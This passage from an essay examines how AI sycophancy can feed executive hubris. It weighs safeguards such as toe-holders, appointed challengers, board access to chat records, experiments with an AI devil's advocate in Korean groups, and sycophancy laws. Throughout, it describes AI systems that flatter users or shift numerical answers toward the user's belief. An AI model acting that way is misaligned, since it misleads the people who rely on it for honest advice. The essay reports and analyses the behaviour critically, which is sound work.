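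Adjustable personalities have a similar weakness. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing experiment on whether developers should match the amount of sycophancy to the user, such as by giving a seasoned manager facts without flattery. The researchers distinguish verbal sycophancy, such as praise and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, in which the AI moves its answer toward the user's belief. A chief executive who turned off the praise might still get a revenue forecast shifted toward her own estimate, and she would have lost an obvious clue that the AI was being agreeable.

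An organization can make some of these checks automatic. Its AI system could rewrite the chief executive's assertions as questions, or write an opposing case for every purchase above $50 million and send it to both her and the finance chief. These checks would run even if she saw no need for correction, though she could avoid them by using an AI on her own phone.

### People who can hold a leader back

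David Owen's preferred safeguard is a person he calls a "toe-holder". In his interview with The Conversation, he credits the term to Louis Howe, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, and gives as examples his own wife and his assistant of 30 years, who both tell him when he is behaving badly. Unlike mentors, he says, toe-holders work with the leader and hold the leader back. They see the leader's conduct every day, and the leader has a relationship with them that is worth keeping.

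The evidence for toe-holders comes from individual careers. Margaret Thatcher's deputy, William Whitelaw, may have restrained her until he resigned. Howe died in 1936, and early the next year Roosevelt tried to add up to six judges to the Supreme Court, a plan that split his party and failed. But Roosevelt had just won 46 of the 48 states, which could have made him overconfident even if Howe had lived. Owen also uses himself as an example, but he admits to having hubris in his character, so he already wanted someone to restrain him. A leader who doesn't want restraint can stop listening to a spouse or replace an assistant.

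AI might weaken this safeguard without anyone deciding to abandon it. The MIT article cites an SAP study in which 74 percent of senior executives trusted AI for advice more than family and friends. SAP sells AI to businesses, and the figure doesn't show that these executives had stopped listening to anyone. It does suggest that some might trust a chatbot's reassurance over a spouse's objection. An AI with a long memory could in principle act as a toe-holder, since it would have a record of how its user had changed. But the chief executive can delete an AI's memory of last year's mistakes, which her husband would still remember.

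A company can also appoint a challenger. Kompella says this should be a named person with access to the evidence and enough status to disagree without penalty. At the pump maker, a director could read the software firm's contracts instead of relying on the chief executive's AI-written memo. But the role can become a formality. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier research that people assigned to play devil's advocate often don't believe the objections they raise, and risk ostracism when they challenge powerful colleagues. The board would do better to choose the challenger, because a chief executive could pick a friend.

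Boards, unlike advisers, can stop a leader who remains certain she is right, but only if the directors have independent information and she doesn't control their seats. Term limits are a cruder safeguard. If hubris does develop over years in office, they limit how far it can grow and the damage it can do. But they also remove leaders who have learned from their mistakes, and they wouldn't have helped in Krafton's dispute, which developed within a few months.

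Records of AI conversations can add to what a board knows. Directors could read whether the AI objected to a plan and whether the chief executive had asked for an evaluation or a justification. Kim's deleted chats show why a company would need to store the records where their author can't erase them. Selective disclosure is another problem. Suppose an AI objects to a plan in 70 percent of its replies. If the chief executive asks ten times in separate sessions, the chance that at least one reply contains no objection is about 97 percent:

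1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

She could then give the board only that reply, so a useful rule would require her to disclose every conversation about the decision. But Kompella thinks senior leaders need somewhere private to test arguments, and a chief executive who expects directors to read her questions may stop admitting her doubts to the AI. A company could limit disclosure to major decisions, or let only the appointed challenger read the full record.

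### Can AI challenge leaders when staff can't?

Researchers at UNIST, a South Korean university, have tested whether AI can voice dissent in groups with unequal power. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025) proposes an AI devil's advocate that would present a junior member's dissent as its own. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". To make the power feel real, the researchers let the seniors decide whether the junior deserved a bonus of 5,000 won (about $3.50), although everyone eventually received the same pay.

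Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran the larger 2026 experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups. They randomly assigned three people in each group to be seniors and one to be the junior, and again gave the seniors a say in the junior's reward. In an online chat, the groups discussed which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors toward a safe choice and the junior toward a bold one.

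Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Afterwards, the juniors rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's objections |
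|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own counterarguments, though they felt no safer. One junior said it helped not to be the only dissenter. Having the AI relay the juniors' objections backfired, apparently because they watched the seniors dismiss arguments that were secretly theirs. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it less credible.

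About 80 percent of the final decisions followed the seniors' preferences. Neither option was correct, so this doesn't prove that the seniors' power suppressed a better idea. Lee and colleagues also deliberately gave power to the three of four members who wanted the safe option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of power from the effect of being in the majority. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI. According to the abstract, relaying messages increased juniors' participation, but they sent about as many messages as before. They typed more characters, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

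The AI challenged the Korean seniors freely, but they lost nothing by ignoring it, whereas ignoring a finance chief can lead to a resignation or a difficult board meeting. In the Nvidia forecasting experiment, many executives reportedly gave ChatGPT's view more weight than their own. They were consulting it for a forecast, while the seniors received objections they hadn't requested. Perhaps people accept an AI's input more readily when they have asked for it, but neither experiment tested this.

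The Korean results and Hutcheson's account of the family company's board both suggest that AI may help more by making disagreement normal than by speaking for a frightened employee. The AI also has to raise good objections. In the number puzzle, random examples helped people more than a chatbot that contradicted their guesses. In the repeated-use experiments, the challenging AI was less popular than the sycophantic one.

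A better test would vary whether an AI, a subordinate or both pointed out the same flaw to a leader. It should also vary whether the leader had asked for criticism, because if an AI's criticism works only when requested, it won't help leaders who never ask.

### Do laws on agreeable AI reach leaders?

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophancy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* quotes their demand that the companies reduce harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) lists 13 recipients and reports that the attorneys general wanted the companies to commit to additional safeguards by January 16, 2026.

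The letter's recipients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, whose general assistants executives use at work. If these companies made their models less sycophantic for everyone, leaders would benefit too. But the letter isn't legally binding, and leaders weren't its main concern. *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents it as a way to protect vulnerable residents after cases of mental health struggles, self-harm and violence. A safeguard that responds to a user's age or signs of crisis would not activate for a calm chief executive planning a bad acquisition.

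California's 2025 law on companion chatbots similarly focuses mainly on self-harm, children and users who might mistake a bot for a person. It exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service, business operations or productivity. A general assistant that a chief executive also treats as a confidant might not be exempt, but the law wouldn't require it to disagree with her. State rules also may not last. *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in March that Tennessee and Oregon had passed AI laws, while the White House had proposed a national framework that would override state rules if Congress adopted it.

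The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering professional use. Kompella explains that it treats many systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and assigning work as high-risk. An AI doesn't automatically fall into this category because an executive chats with it privately about a difficult colleague, but her company could face legal trouble if it fed the AI's answer into a formal personnel process. These employment rules mainly protect the colleague, and they wouldn't apply if the executive used the same AI to talk herself into a $400 million acquisition.
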